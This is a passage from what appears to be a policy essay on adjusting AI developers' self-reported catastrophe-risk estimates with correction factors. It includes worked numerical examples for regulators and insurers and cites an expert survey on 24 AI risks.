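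A fixed factor would penalise candid developers. Suppose a regulator multiplies the odds by 10 and refuses any model with a corrected risk above 5 per cent. A developer that reports a 1 per cent risk would be refused, because its corrected risk is 9.2 per cent, while a developer that reports 0.1 per cent for an identical model would pass with a corrected risk of about 1 per cent. Most developers now describe risk only in words, so the correction would not apply to them at all. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning a high default risk to any developer that gave no figure or could not support the one it gave. This default would resemble the Treasury's generic percentages for public bodies without their own data, and it would give developers a reason to produce better evidence.

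Too large a factor would block useful systems. Suppose the regulator accepts risks up to 1 in 1,000 and uses a factor of 100 when the true factor is 3. It would refuse every model with a claimed risk above 1 in 100,000, including many whose true risk is far below the limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* addresses the related worry that tiny probabilities of an enormous disaster would prohibit almost anything, and replies that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply is fair for the researchers' median of 5 per cent, but weaker if the risk is large only because an official multiplied it by 100. While the factor remains a guess, it would be safer to use it to require more evidence or stronger safeguards than to refuse a model outright.

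### When a rough factor is enough

A rough correction factor is enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in a million and the right factor is between 20 and 1,000, so the corrected risk is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000. If any risk above 1 in 100,000 requires an independent estimate, the developer needs one wherever the risk falls in that range. But if no model may exceed a risk of 1 in 10,000, the model would pass at the low end of the range and fail at the high end, so the regulator would need a calibrated factor.

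An insurer also needs a corrected probability, because the expected cost of covering a $10 billion loss is $200,000 at 1 in 50,000 and $10 million at 1 in 1,000. A regulator comparing two developers would need to know whether one understates its risk more than the other, since applying the same correction factor to both never changes which looks safer.

Agreement within a factor of ten can be very informative when deciding which risks to examine more closely. The 272 experts thought that even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, each of 24 AI risks would still have more than a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. If those judgements are ten times too high, each chance is still more than 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. A developer that rates one of these risks "very low" should have to explain the difference.
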